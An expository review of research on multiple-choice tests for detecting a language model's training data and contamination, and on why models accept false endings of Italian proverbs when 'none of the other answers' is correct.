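In a multiple-choice test for training data, a model has to pick an original passage from among paraphrases of it. All the options have the same names and events, so knowing the plot doesn't help, and a model should find the original more easily if it has seen it before. But a correct choice is evidence of training only to the extent that the model would have done worse without having seen the text. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), GPT-4o picked the original paragraph from a technical book over three paraphrases 78% of the time, even for books published after its training data ended.

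Membership inference is the wider task of deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Authors want to know whether AI companies have used their books, and benchmark designers want to know whether their test questions were in the training data. Most companies keep their training data secret, and many commercial models return text without token probabilities.

A multiple-choice question works with any of these models. The model answers with a single letter, so it doesn't have to write copyrighted text, which it might refuse to do. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that recited the opening of *Gone with the Wind* in response to a prompt in October 2023 but refused the same prompt in January 2024.

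### One original among three paraphrases

Duarte and colleagues tested their method, DE-COP, on about 34 random passages from each of 165 books. Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote three paraphrases of each passage, and the researchers asked other models which of the four texts was verbatim from the named book. Because models often favour one position in a list, they asked each question 24 times, once for every order of the options. Thirty passages therefore give 720 answers, and a book's score is the share of correct answers.

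As the baseline for DE-COP, Duarte and colleagues used each model's score on books published in 2023 or later, which it could not have seen, instead of the 25% expected from guessing. The suspect books came out in 2021 or earlier, and many were best-sellers. If a model scores clearly higher on a suspect book than on the new ones, DE-COP treats the book as part of the model's training data.

The study also gave ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 two recall tests on the suspect books. In the completion test, the model received 32 or 50 tokens and had to continue the text for the same number of tokens, with more than 80% similarity to the original. The other test was a version of name cloze that masked a common noun if the passage contained no name.

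| Test on suspect books | ChatGPT | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the passage after 32 tokens | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Continues the passage after 50 tokens | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Supplies the missing name or noun | 31.1% | 38.7% |
| Picks the original from four options | 72.0% | 73.4% |

Both models picked the original in more than 70% of their answers about books they could hardly continue. The 50-token completion test gave a longer cue but was harder, presumably because the model had to write more text. However, the size of the gap is a poor measure of memory because the quiz scores include lucky guesses and choices based on other clues.

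To measure how well the quiz separates old books from new ones, Duarte and colleagues used the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how many suspect books a test catches, and how many new books it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a book changes. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Compare every suspect book with every new book and count how often the suspect book scores higher:

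AUROC = (pairs in which the suspect book scores higher + half of the ties) / all pairs

A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the groups, and 1 means every suspect book scores above every new one. *Inside-Out* used the same kind of count to compare correct and incorrect answers.

Across five models, DE-COP's average AUROC was 0.921. The best alternative, which compares a model's predictions for a passage with its predictions for the same passage in lower case, averaged 0.900, so DE-COP's lead was only about 2%. Duarte and colleagues present the result as a 9.6% improvement over Min-K% Prob, a newer method that examines a passage's least probable tokens and averaged 0.840.

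The researchers also tried DE-COP on 50 arXiv papers, because developers commonly include arXiv in training data. It separated old papers from new ones well for Claude 2.1, with an AUROC of 0.908, and less well for Llama 2 70B, with 0.726. *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs* (2025) reports only 0.503, about chance, for two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. Those models probably trained on the older papers and the quiz failed to detect it, so a low score is poor evidence that a developer left a text out.

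### GPT-4o and the O'Reilly books

Rosenblat and colleagues applied DE-COP to 34 books from O'Reilly Media, whose chief executive, Tim O'Reilly, is one of the researchers. Most of the text is behind a paywall, and OpenAI had no licence to use it. If an OpenAI model recognised the paywalled text, that could suggest the company had trained on it without permission. The table shows the results for three models.

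| Model | Training data ends | Correct choices on later books | AUROC on paywalled text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 31% | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 57% | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 78% | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) |

For GPT-4o, the AUROC compares 19 books from before the cutoff with 5 from after it, in 95 pairs. A value of 0.82 means that the older book had the higher score in about 78 of them. The researchers calculated the interval by randomly resampling the books and their paragraphs 1,000 times and recomputing the AUROC each time. The interval is wide because each of the five later books is in a fifth of the pairs, so one unusual book can change the result considerably.

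*Building Green Software*, one of the "unseen" books, came out in March 2024, but O'Reilly had put draft chapters online in July 2023, before GPT-4o's training data ended. The model identified its text as often as text from the suspect books. Leaving the book out raises the AUROC for free and paywalled text combined from 0.79 to 0.86. Nine chapters of another "unseen" book were also online before the cutoff. If GPT-4o was trained on these drafts, the published AUROC is too low.

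Rosenblat and colleagues also shuffled the labels "before" and "after" among the books 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the shuffles produced an AUROC as high as GPT-4o's 0.82, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But 5% produced about 0.75 or more, so a small set of books can give a fairly high value by chance.

The method of calculation can also make a weak result look stronger. Duarte and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the two groups, used it to turn each book's score into a yes or no, and then computed the AUROC. When Rosenblat and colleagues did the same, GPT-4o mini's result on paywalled text rose from 0.56 to 0.66, although the model's answers had not changed. Choosing and evaluating a threshold on the same books lets random differences count as evidence.

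GPT-4o's AUROC was only 0.64 when the researchers compared single paragraphs instead of whole books. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) also applies DE-COP to 600 single passages and reports scores of about 58 to 63 out of 100 for GPT-3.5. One correct choice is therefore very weak evidence that a paragraph was in the training data, though many such choices may add up to evidence about a book.

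GPT-4o's AUROC was also lower for the free previews (0.64) than for the paywalled text (0.82). Rosenblat and colleagues give this difference little weight as evidence that OpenAI made particular use of paywalled copies, because the previews consist largely of chapter openings, which are written differently from the rest. When they compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled one, the free passages had the higher AUROC (0.80 against 0.74), and the difference was not statistically significant.

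### Distractors that differ by a few words

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) used distractors much closer to the original. It tested for contamination, in which a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data and inflate the model's score. GPT-4 reworded each benchmark item by replacing words with synonyms while keeping the meaning and sentence structure. The model under test then chose from five options: the original, three reworded versions and "none of the above".

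To account for GPT-4's preference for certain answer positions, Golchin and Surdeanu first gave it a quiz without the originals. In 100 questions about AG News, a collection of news stories, it chose the first option 29 times, "none" 71 times and the other three positions never. It still never chose the second option when they put a new rewording there, but chose it 88 times when they put the original there. Something about the original itself therefore affected the choice, although this could have been its style as well as its familiarity.

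GPT-4 chose the original 80 times when it was in third place and 75 times when it was in fourth. Golchin and Surdeanu use the highest rate for any position, here 88%, as their upper estimate of contamination. For the lower estimate, they apply the guessing correction but replace 1/k with the share of questions in which the model chose that same position when the original was absent.

The best evidence for the quiz comes from an experiment with known training data. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on 1,000 items from each of two datasets that were too recent for the models to have seen. The models then picked the original for 70% to 88% of the items they had trained on. For other items from the same datasets, they picked it at most 5% of the time when the quiz contained only such items, but 10% to 26% of the time when half the quiz came from the training items. The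 models could complete at most 1% of the items they had trained on, so the quiz detected training that a completion test missed.

The researchers then compared the two tests on seven well-known benchmarks. In the completion test, the model received 40% to 70% of an item and had to write the rest, and near-exact matches also counted. The table gives the share of items completed and the lower estimate from the quiz, both as percentages. Llama 2 completed none of the items.

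| Benchmark | GPT-4 completed | GPT-4 recognised | GPT-3.5 completed | GPT-3.5 recognised | Llama 2 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news stories) | 3 | 91 | 0 | 80 | 17 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 7 | 95 | 2 | 78 | 11 |
| SAMSum (chat summaries) | 0 | 76 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0 | 82 | 0 | 46 | 4 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0 | 80 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 1 | 60 | 1 | 65 | 30 |
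| WNLI (sentence pairs) | 15 | 45 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

These gaps are as large as any between recall and recognition in poetry, but there are reasons for caution about the GPT-4 columns. The experiment with known training data did not include GPT-4, so nobody knows how often it would pick an original it had never seen. GPT-4 also wrote the distractors, and it may be good at spotting its own wording. Duarte and colleagues found a hint of this in Claude 2.1, whose AUROC was higher with paraphrases by Claude 2 (0.948) than with paraphrases by ChatGPT (0.884).

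OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4 do not rule out false alarms. The company reported that about 25% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, overlapped with the model's training data, while the quiz's lower estimate was 56%. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that the quiz found contamination that OpenAI had missed, because OpenAI searched only for matching strings of 50 characters in a sample of items, but false alarms would also produce a higher estimate. The quiz also flagged 79% of the training portion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on nearly all of that portion, so the result suggests that the quiz can detect contamination but can't show how often it raises a false alarm.

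### Choosing correctly without having seen the text

The options can give the answer away even to someone who hasn't seen the question. One DE-COP question uses a passage in which Harry Potter is looking for the train to Hogwarts. The original has 119 words, and the paraphrases have between 84 and 94. The original spells out the numbers in "eleven o'clock" and "ten minutes", where all three paraphrases use digits. A reader who had never heard of Harry Potter could pick the original as the odd one out. Testers could measure the effect of such clues by showing models the four options and asking for a letter, without naming the book or mentioning an original.

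Duarte and colleagues defended their test with an experiment on people. Ten readers picked the original only 34% of the time, and they did better on new books than on old ones, while the models did better on old ones. The researchers concluded that the models' high scores came from training. But some of the readers were not native English speakers, and models may notice differences that people miss. GPT-4o scored 78% on later O'Reilly books, which shows that a strong model can often find an original without having trained on it. The usual correction for guessing would turn that 78% into 71%, which would wrongly suggest that GPT-4o had memorised most of the text in books that were largely unavailable when its training data ended.

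One likely clue is the difference between human and machine prose. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes of models' internal activity separated human from AI text well. Their median scores would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.83 for short chats and over 0.99 for textbook summaries, if the measurements follow a normal distribution. But when the models were asked directly who had written a text, their answers did not reflect this information, and several tended to mistake human text for AI text and AI text for human. A quiz may make the information easier to use, because the model can compare an original with three paraphrases side by side.

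The age of a text can also be a clue. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a simple program could tell the old texts in such benchmarks from the new ones without using a language model. One of the benchmarks was BookMIA, which supplied 90 of DE-COP's 165 books. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914 on BookMIA, while the best published method reached 0.880. Das and colleagues expected DE-COP's set of books to have the same flaw but did not test it.

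Rosenblat and colleagues reply that DE-COP compares each passage only with paraphrases of itself, which contain the same names, dates and ideas. They also point to GPT-4o mini, whose training data ends in the same month as GPT-4o's. If changes in language over time produced the result, both models should have separated the books, but GPT-4o mini hardly did.

The reply is persuasive about vocabulary, since old words alone do not make a passage stand out from its paraphrases. But originals from one period could still be easier to spot than those from another, as they were for Duarte's readers. GPT-4o might also detect differences in style that GPT-4o mini does not.

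When Rosenblat and colleagues divided the books at false cutoff dates before the real one, GPT-4o's AUROC for single paragraphs fell from 0.635 to between 0.53 and 0.58. This supports their reading, although the interval around 0.635 runs from 0.50 to 0.75. They also had two other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, paraphrase a sample of the paragraphs. GPT-4o's AUROC for whole books was 0.85 and 0.81 with the new paraphrases, compared with 0.74 with the original ones on the same sample, so the result does not depend on one paraphraser's style.

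*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes the more general objection that accusing a developer of using a text requires knowing how often the test would flag a text the developer had not used. Measuring that rate requires unused texts from the same source as the suspect text. Books published later don't qualify, because they differ from the suspect text in more than whether the model was trained on them.

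### Results when the training data is known

Researchers can meet this objection with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts from nine parts of that data with unused texts from the same sources. The two groups were similar in length and vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The researchers also discarded unused texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. A word-counting classifier then scored 0.50 at telling the two groups apart, the same as guessing.

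On these texts, the Data Contamination Quiz averaged an AUROC of 0.49 across four models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An earlier completion test by Golchin and Surdeanu also averaged 0.49. The best method, which compares a text's probability with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it, reached 0.68.

The quiz failed even where the models had retained clear traces of the text. On the GSM8K problems, eight methods that use token probabilities averaged an AUROC of 0.88. The quiz averaged 0.53 across GSM8K and the other set of text from the same stage of training. A model can evidently assign higher probabilities to texts it has seen and still not choose them in a multiple-choice question.

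This does not refute Golchin and Surdeanu's experiment with known training data. Further training on 1,000 items probably leaves much stronger traces than a few appearances in pretraining. The OLMo models are also much smaller than the commercial models these tests usually target, and Shi and colleagues did not test DE-COP. But their result makes it risky to assume the quiz works on ordinary pretraining data.

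A recall test that allows several attempts and partial credit can detect training data better than a multiple-choice quiz. DE-COP allowed the quiz 24 answers per passage but the completion test only one. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, instead sampled many continuations and measured how much of the true text appeared in them as matching sequences of words. On a set of old and new Wikipedia passages, their method had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.62 for two versions of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 and 0.54 for DE-COP on the same passages. Das and colleagues had shown that word counts alone could separate the old passages from the new ones very well, so the scores may reflect the passages' age as well as the models' memory.

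### Controls for a recognition test

A sound test needs unseen texts of the same kind as the suspect ones. The signs that distinguish human from AI writing vary between kinds of text, according to *Represented but misread*, so a model's success rate on news stories is a poor guide to its success rate on novels. Hallinan and colleagues kept the subject constant by using two versions of similar length of the same Wikipedia article, one from before 2017 and one from 2024 or later. Testers must also check that the unseen texts were unavailable, as *Building Green Software* shows.

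The distractors should come from the same source as the right answer. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh's options are all genuine Hafez verses, so none stands out as machine-written, though a distractor may still fit the couplet badly. For prose, an author could write four versions of a paragraph, publish one chosen at random and keep the others private. Because the choice was random, a model that had not trained on the book would pick the published version 25% of the time on average. The false-alarm rate would therefore be known in advance, but the method can only work for books that have not yet been published.

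The most direct comparison is with a model known not to have seen the text, ideally one that is otherwise identical, as Banaei and colleagues had for OLMo 2. An older commercial model is a poor substitute because it may be worse at the quiz itself. On unseen books, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 31% and GPT-4o scored 78%.

Suppose a model picks the original for 84% of passages, and an otherwise identical model that wasn't trained on them picks it for 78%. The correction gives (0.84 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 27%, if the second model's score is the baseline. It would give 79% if the baseline were blind guessing among four options, but most of that apparent memory would come from the model's ability to pick the original without having seen it.

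Testers also need to shuffle the options so that a model's preference for certain positions doesn't inflate its score. Shuffling can't reveal memory that this preference hides, though. A model that always answers A will score exactly 25% over all 24 orders of four options, however well it remembers the text. Questions with no correct option, like those in Golchin and Surdeanu's first quiz, show how strong the preference is and how readily a model accepts a wrong answer.

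## Italian proverbs: models that know the ending but accept a false one

*Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProverbIT, a benchmark on which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick completed 88 of 100 common Italian proverbs from their opening words. When it saw the same openings with four false endings and the option "none of the other answers", it correctly answered "none" for only six. The models had difficulty rejecting false endings, but most could recognise the true one. When the true ending was on the list, Llama 4 Maverick picked it for 75 proverbs, and 11 of the 13 models tested did better at choosing than at completing. The results therefore only appear to be the reverse of the Hafez results.

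### Four false endings and three tasks

Three of the researchers, all native speakers of Italian, selected the proverbs from a list of 200 and split each into a beginning and an ending. The team then wrote four false endings for each one. Their English illustration uses "Actions speak louder than words":

| Option | Kind of false ending | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sounds like the true ending, often absurd | prouder than swords |
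| B | Literal synonym | at higher volume compared to speech |
| C | Opposite | quieter than words |
| D | Trivial | when they do |

Option E, "none of the other answers", was always correct. The prompt told the model to complete the proverb "exactly" and stated that the options contained no typing errors. Mensa and colleagues added the remark about typing errors because models often answered as if the user had made a mistake.

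Another version of the task added the true ending as an extra option. In the completion task, the model saw only the beginning of the proverb. Each model answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted.

The completion task's instruction was to answer exactly, but an ending passed if its similarity to the true one exceeded 0.8 in at least two of the three runs. Mensa and colleagues used a standard Python library, whose usual score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both strings. By that formula, "prouder than swords" scores 0.89 against "louder than words" and would pass. Models probably seldom write such endings unprompted, so the looser standard should not have raised the completion scores much. But the same ending could count as correct in one task and as an error in the other.

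### Scores with and without the true ending

The table gives the percentage of proverbs each model got right.

| Model | Completes the proverb | Picks the true ending when listed | Answers "none" when it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (thinking) | 91 | 98 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 94 | 99 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 (thinking) | 89 | 100 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 96 | 99 | 73 |
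| Qwen 3 (thinking) | 74 | 94 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 92 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 94 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92 | 93 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 68 | 71 | 28 |
| Grok 3 | 94 | 95 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 85 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 | 75 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67 | 48 | 4 |

Most models do only slightly better at choosing among six options than at completing the proverbs, and some of that advantage comes from lucky guesses. After correction for guessing, seven models still score higher at choosing, and Grok 3 scores the same on both tasks. Most of the models can complete nearly all the proverbs, which leaves little room for a higher score at choosing.

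Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B are the exceptions. Llama completed at least 13 proverbs whose endings it did not pick from the list, and Gemma at least 19. Tulving's students similarly failed to recognise words they could recall.

Removing the true ending lowered every model's score. Grok 3 fell from 95% to 26%, so it failed to reject the false endings of at least 68 proverbs that it could complete. Thinking helped much more with rejection than with recall. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's rejection score from 46% to 73%, but its completion score only from 93% to 96%.

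### The decision criterion

To pick the true ending from a list, a model only has to find the option that best matches its memory. To answer "none", it also has to decide whether the best match is good enough. Witnesses face the same problem when the police show them a line-up that may not include the culprit. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018) describes a simple rule in which the witness finds the face with the strongest memory signal, identifies that person if the signal exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejects the whole line-up. In signal detection theory, this threshold is called the decision criterion.

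Suppose a model scores each ending from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the remembered proverb. "Louder than words" gets 95, the synonym 80, the opposite 60, the sound-alike 50 and the trivial ending 30. The answer then depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | True ending listed | True ending missing |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Picks the true ending | Accepts the synonym |
| 90 | Picks the true ending | Answers "none" |
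| 97 | Answers "none" | Answers "none" |

The model's memory is the same in every row. If "none" were not an option, the model would pick the true ending every time, whatever its criterion. A model with a criterion of 70 would get every question right when the true ending is listed and every question wrong when it is missing.

In practice, the strength of the match varies from one question to the next, so a stricter criterion prevents some false acceptances but causes some false rejections. Two numbers separate a model's ability to tell the cases apart from its willingness to accept an option. Let H be the share of questions it answers when the right answer is available, and F the share it answers when the right answer is missing:

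d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher sensitivity, d′, means the model separates the two cases better. The model tends to accept options when c is negative and reject them when c is positive.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested two of Google's models on questions about long passages. They removed the right answer from some questions and included "none of these" as an option in every question. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 73.0% of the answerable questions and 12.0% of the unanswerable ones, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 83.6% and 24.2%. Their sensitivities are close, at about 1.8 and 1.7, but their criteria differ, at 0.28 and −0.14. Flash-Lite accepted twice as many false answers mainly because it had a lower threshold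 for answering.

Training can also move the criterion. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option, using both correct and incorrect answers as examples. Compared with a version trained without such questions, it was more accurate when "none" was right (57.7% against 28.5%), less accurate when "none" was wrong (54.7% against 64.1%), and about the same on ordinary questions (63.6% against 63.2%). A stricter criterion would produce this pattern, since ordinary questions can be answered without a criterion.

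Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, shifted the criterion more directly, in a task where models judged whether a situation called for using a tool. They added a pattern to a model's internal activity that made it more likely to act, then trained a copy of the model to reproduce this behaviour without the added pattern. In the four models they trained, the criterion moved without a significant change in sensitivity. But Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that raising the temperature changed both the criterion and sensitivity in three models judging facts.

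ProverbIT doesn't report enough to calculate either number. When the true ending is listed, its accuracy score doesn't show whether a wrong answer was "none" or a false ending. Still, the scores suggest a lenient criterion in models such as Grok 3, which nearly always picks the true ending when it is listed but usually picks a false one instead of "none" when it is missing.

### Synonyms and reasoning traces

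The literal synonym was the most common wrong answer, making up 1,213 of the 2,110 errors (57%) across all 13 models and three runs. The opposite made up 22%, the sound-alike 12% and the trivial ending 8%. The models that made the fewest errors had the strongest preference for the synonym. For example, o3 chose it in 34 of its 39 wrong answers. Gemma 3 27B chose the sound-alike slightly more often than the synonym.

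Synonyms are also the false endings that a model with a lenient criterion should accept most often, because they are closest in meaning to the true ones. Some of ProverbIT's synonyms are very close. For the Italian proverb that a game is good when it doesn't last long ("dura poco"), option B is "è breve" ("it is short"). To reject this ending, someone must remember the exact words and also require them.

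Mensa and colleagues examined DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, the two models whose full reasoning traces were available. Both models' traces often included the proverb's true ending, even before a wrong answer. The researchers counted these mentions across all traces, so the totals don't show how many wrong answers followed a correct recollection.

In one trace, R1 correctly recalls that the Italian version of "all that glitters is not gold" ends "quel che luccica", and notes that none of the options contains "luccica". It then argues that it need not answer "none", because the sound-alike "quel che lucida" and "ciò che brilla" ("what shines") both preserve the meaning. It settles on the sound-alike but gives the letter for "ciò che brilla".

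One of Qwen 3's errors was instead a failure of recall. The Italian counterpart of "out of sight, out of mind" is literally "far from the eyes, far from the heart". Qwen 3 recalled the ending as "close to the heart" and chose the option with those words. A stricter criterion would not have prevented this error, because the false ending exactly matched the one the model recalled. Qwen 3 completed only 74% of the proverbs, so some of its other errors may have the same cause.

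Some errors arose after the reasoning had finished. In 14 of Qwen 3's 113 wrong responses and 5 of R1's 87, the final letter did not match the conclusion of the reasoning trace, which was correct every time.

### Lack of understanding or an expectation that one option fits

Mensa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised patterns and lack a deeper understanding of the proverbs. The models' choice of synonyms is weak evidence for this. A model that had memorised only the sequence of words would be unlikely to choose "ciò che brilla", and R1 chose it after correctly explaining the proverb. Choosing absurd or opposite endings is better evidence, but the strongest models rarely did so.

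The models may instead answer as if one of the endings is acceptable. The prompt encourages this by asking them to choose an option to complete the proverb. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models generally approach multiple choice this way.

Models also accept wrong answers to simple sums, where lack of understanding is an unlikely explanation. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models sums with two wrong answers and told them to respond only with A or B. They counted a response as successful if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct answer anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every sum right when the correct answer was listed, succeeded 0.1% of the time without a hint. It succeeded 99% of the time when the prompt warned that the answer might not be among the options, although this warning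 gave no help with the arithmetic.

Post-training may contribute to the expectation. DeepSeekMath 7B succeeded on 92% of these sums as a base model and on 12% after instruction tuning. A version with additional training on human preferences succeeded on all of them, so post-training doesn't always have this effect.

People also differ in whether they question the options. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people a test with three trick questions that had no right answer. The average participant spotted 2.02 of them, but 14 people spotted none, so at least 29 of the other 36 spotted all three. Since everyone got at least 24 of the 27 ordinary questions right, participants probably differed in what they thought the test allowed. Similarly, witnesses guess more often when the instructions imply that the culprit is in the line-up, according to *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying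 eyewitness decisions*.

More recent models still choose wrong options, though less often when the prompt includes a warning. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions and let models abstain. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in every run of the original test, to rule out ignorance as far as possible. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0.

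With only these rules in the prompt, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option for 31.2% of the questions. When the prompt also included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid, the figure fell to 9.1%. With that instruction, changing the penalty to half a point or 2 points made almost no difference. Under the same instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option for 10.2% of its questions and Claude Sonnet 5 for 19.4%.

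The scoring rule helps to explain the effect of the instruction. A guess with probability p of being right scores 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p exceeds 20%. A model that expects one option to be right can therefore reasonably guess, while one that knows all the options are wrong should abstain. Models still make some wrong choices after the warning, so expecting a right option cannot be the whole explanation.

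The expectation that one of the five options is right also doesn't rule out E in ProverbIT, because E is "none of the other answers". To favour a false ending, a model would need the weaker expectation that "none" is seldom the right answer, which may well be true of the tests in its training data.

### "None of the others" in other tests

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) reports this pattern in real exams. To test whether models reason or rely on memory, the researchers used the same option, replacing the right answer to thousands of questions with "none of the other answers". The questions came from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and from unpublished Spanish university entrance exams. Average accuracy fell by 57% on MMLU and 50% on the entrance exams, relative to the original scores. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5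 Sonnet from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the losses as evidence that models depend on memorised associations. A model that recalls an answer without checking the alternatives could fail when that answer is missing. But GPT-3.5 scored 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must have been avoiding "none" or favouring particular wrong answers. A strong bias against "none" would produce such a score however the model had learned the subject.

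Their comparison of languages doesn't support the memorisation account either. The average loss was slightly larger in translation than in the original language for both sets, at 58.4% against 56.9% on MMLU and 50.2% against 49.8% on the entrance exams. They expected the opposite, because models are more likely to have seen the questions in the original language. The larger loss on the public MMLU questions does fit their account, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

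Tam and colleagues found that the wording of the option also affects how often a model chooses it. When the right answer was missing, GPT-4o mini chose "none of the above" for 47.6% of the questions but "answer not found" for only 37.6%, although its knowledge of the subject was the same.

Thinking seems to reduce the losses here, as it does with proverbs. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answers to 68 medical questions in the same way, and a clinician checked that "none" was now correct. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%. Llama 3.3 70B, which lacks R1's training in thinking, fell from 81% to 43%.

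In these tests, "none" takes the place of the right answer, so its position can vary. In ProverbIT, "none" is always the last option, E, and the synonym is always B, so a preference for certain letters could affect both the scores and the types of error. A model that always answered E would score 100%. o3 did not do this, since it picked the true ending 98% of the time when it was available. Mensa and colleagues left shuffling the options to future work.

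The benchmark's second version keeps the fixed order. Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *ProverbIT*, prepared it for CALAMITA, a joint project to test language models in Italian. They ran each question once at a temperature of 0 and did not include the task with the true ending among the options. The four open models they tested are older or smaller than most of the original 13:

| Model | Completes the proverb | Answers "none" |
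|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 3% |
| LLaMAntino 3 ANITA 8B | 13% | 5% |
| Minerva 7B | 13% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 70B repeats the earlier pattern, including a preference for synonyms, which it chose for 56 proverbs. The smaller models' completion scores probably understate what they remember, because they often lost marks for adding text around the ending. Minerva 7B chose B for 62 proverbs and A for five, and gave no valid letter for the other 33. The synonym was always option B, so it is impossible to tell whether Minerva preferred the synonym or just the letter.
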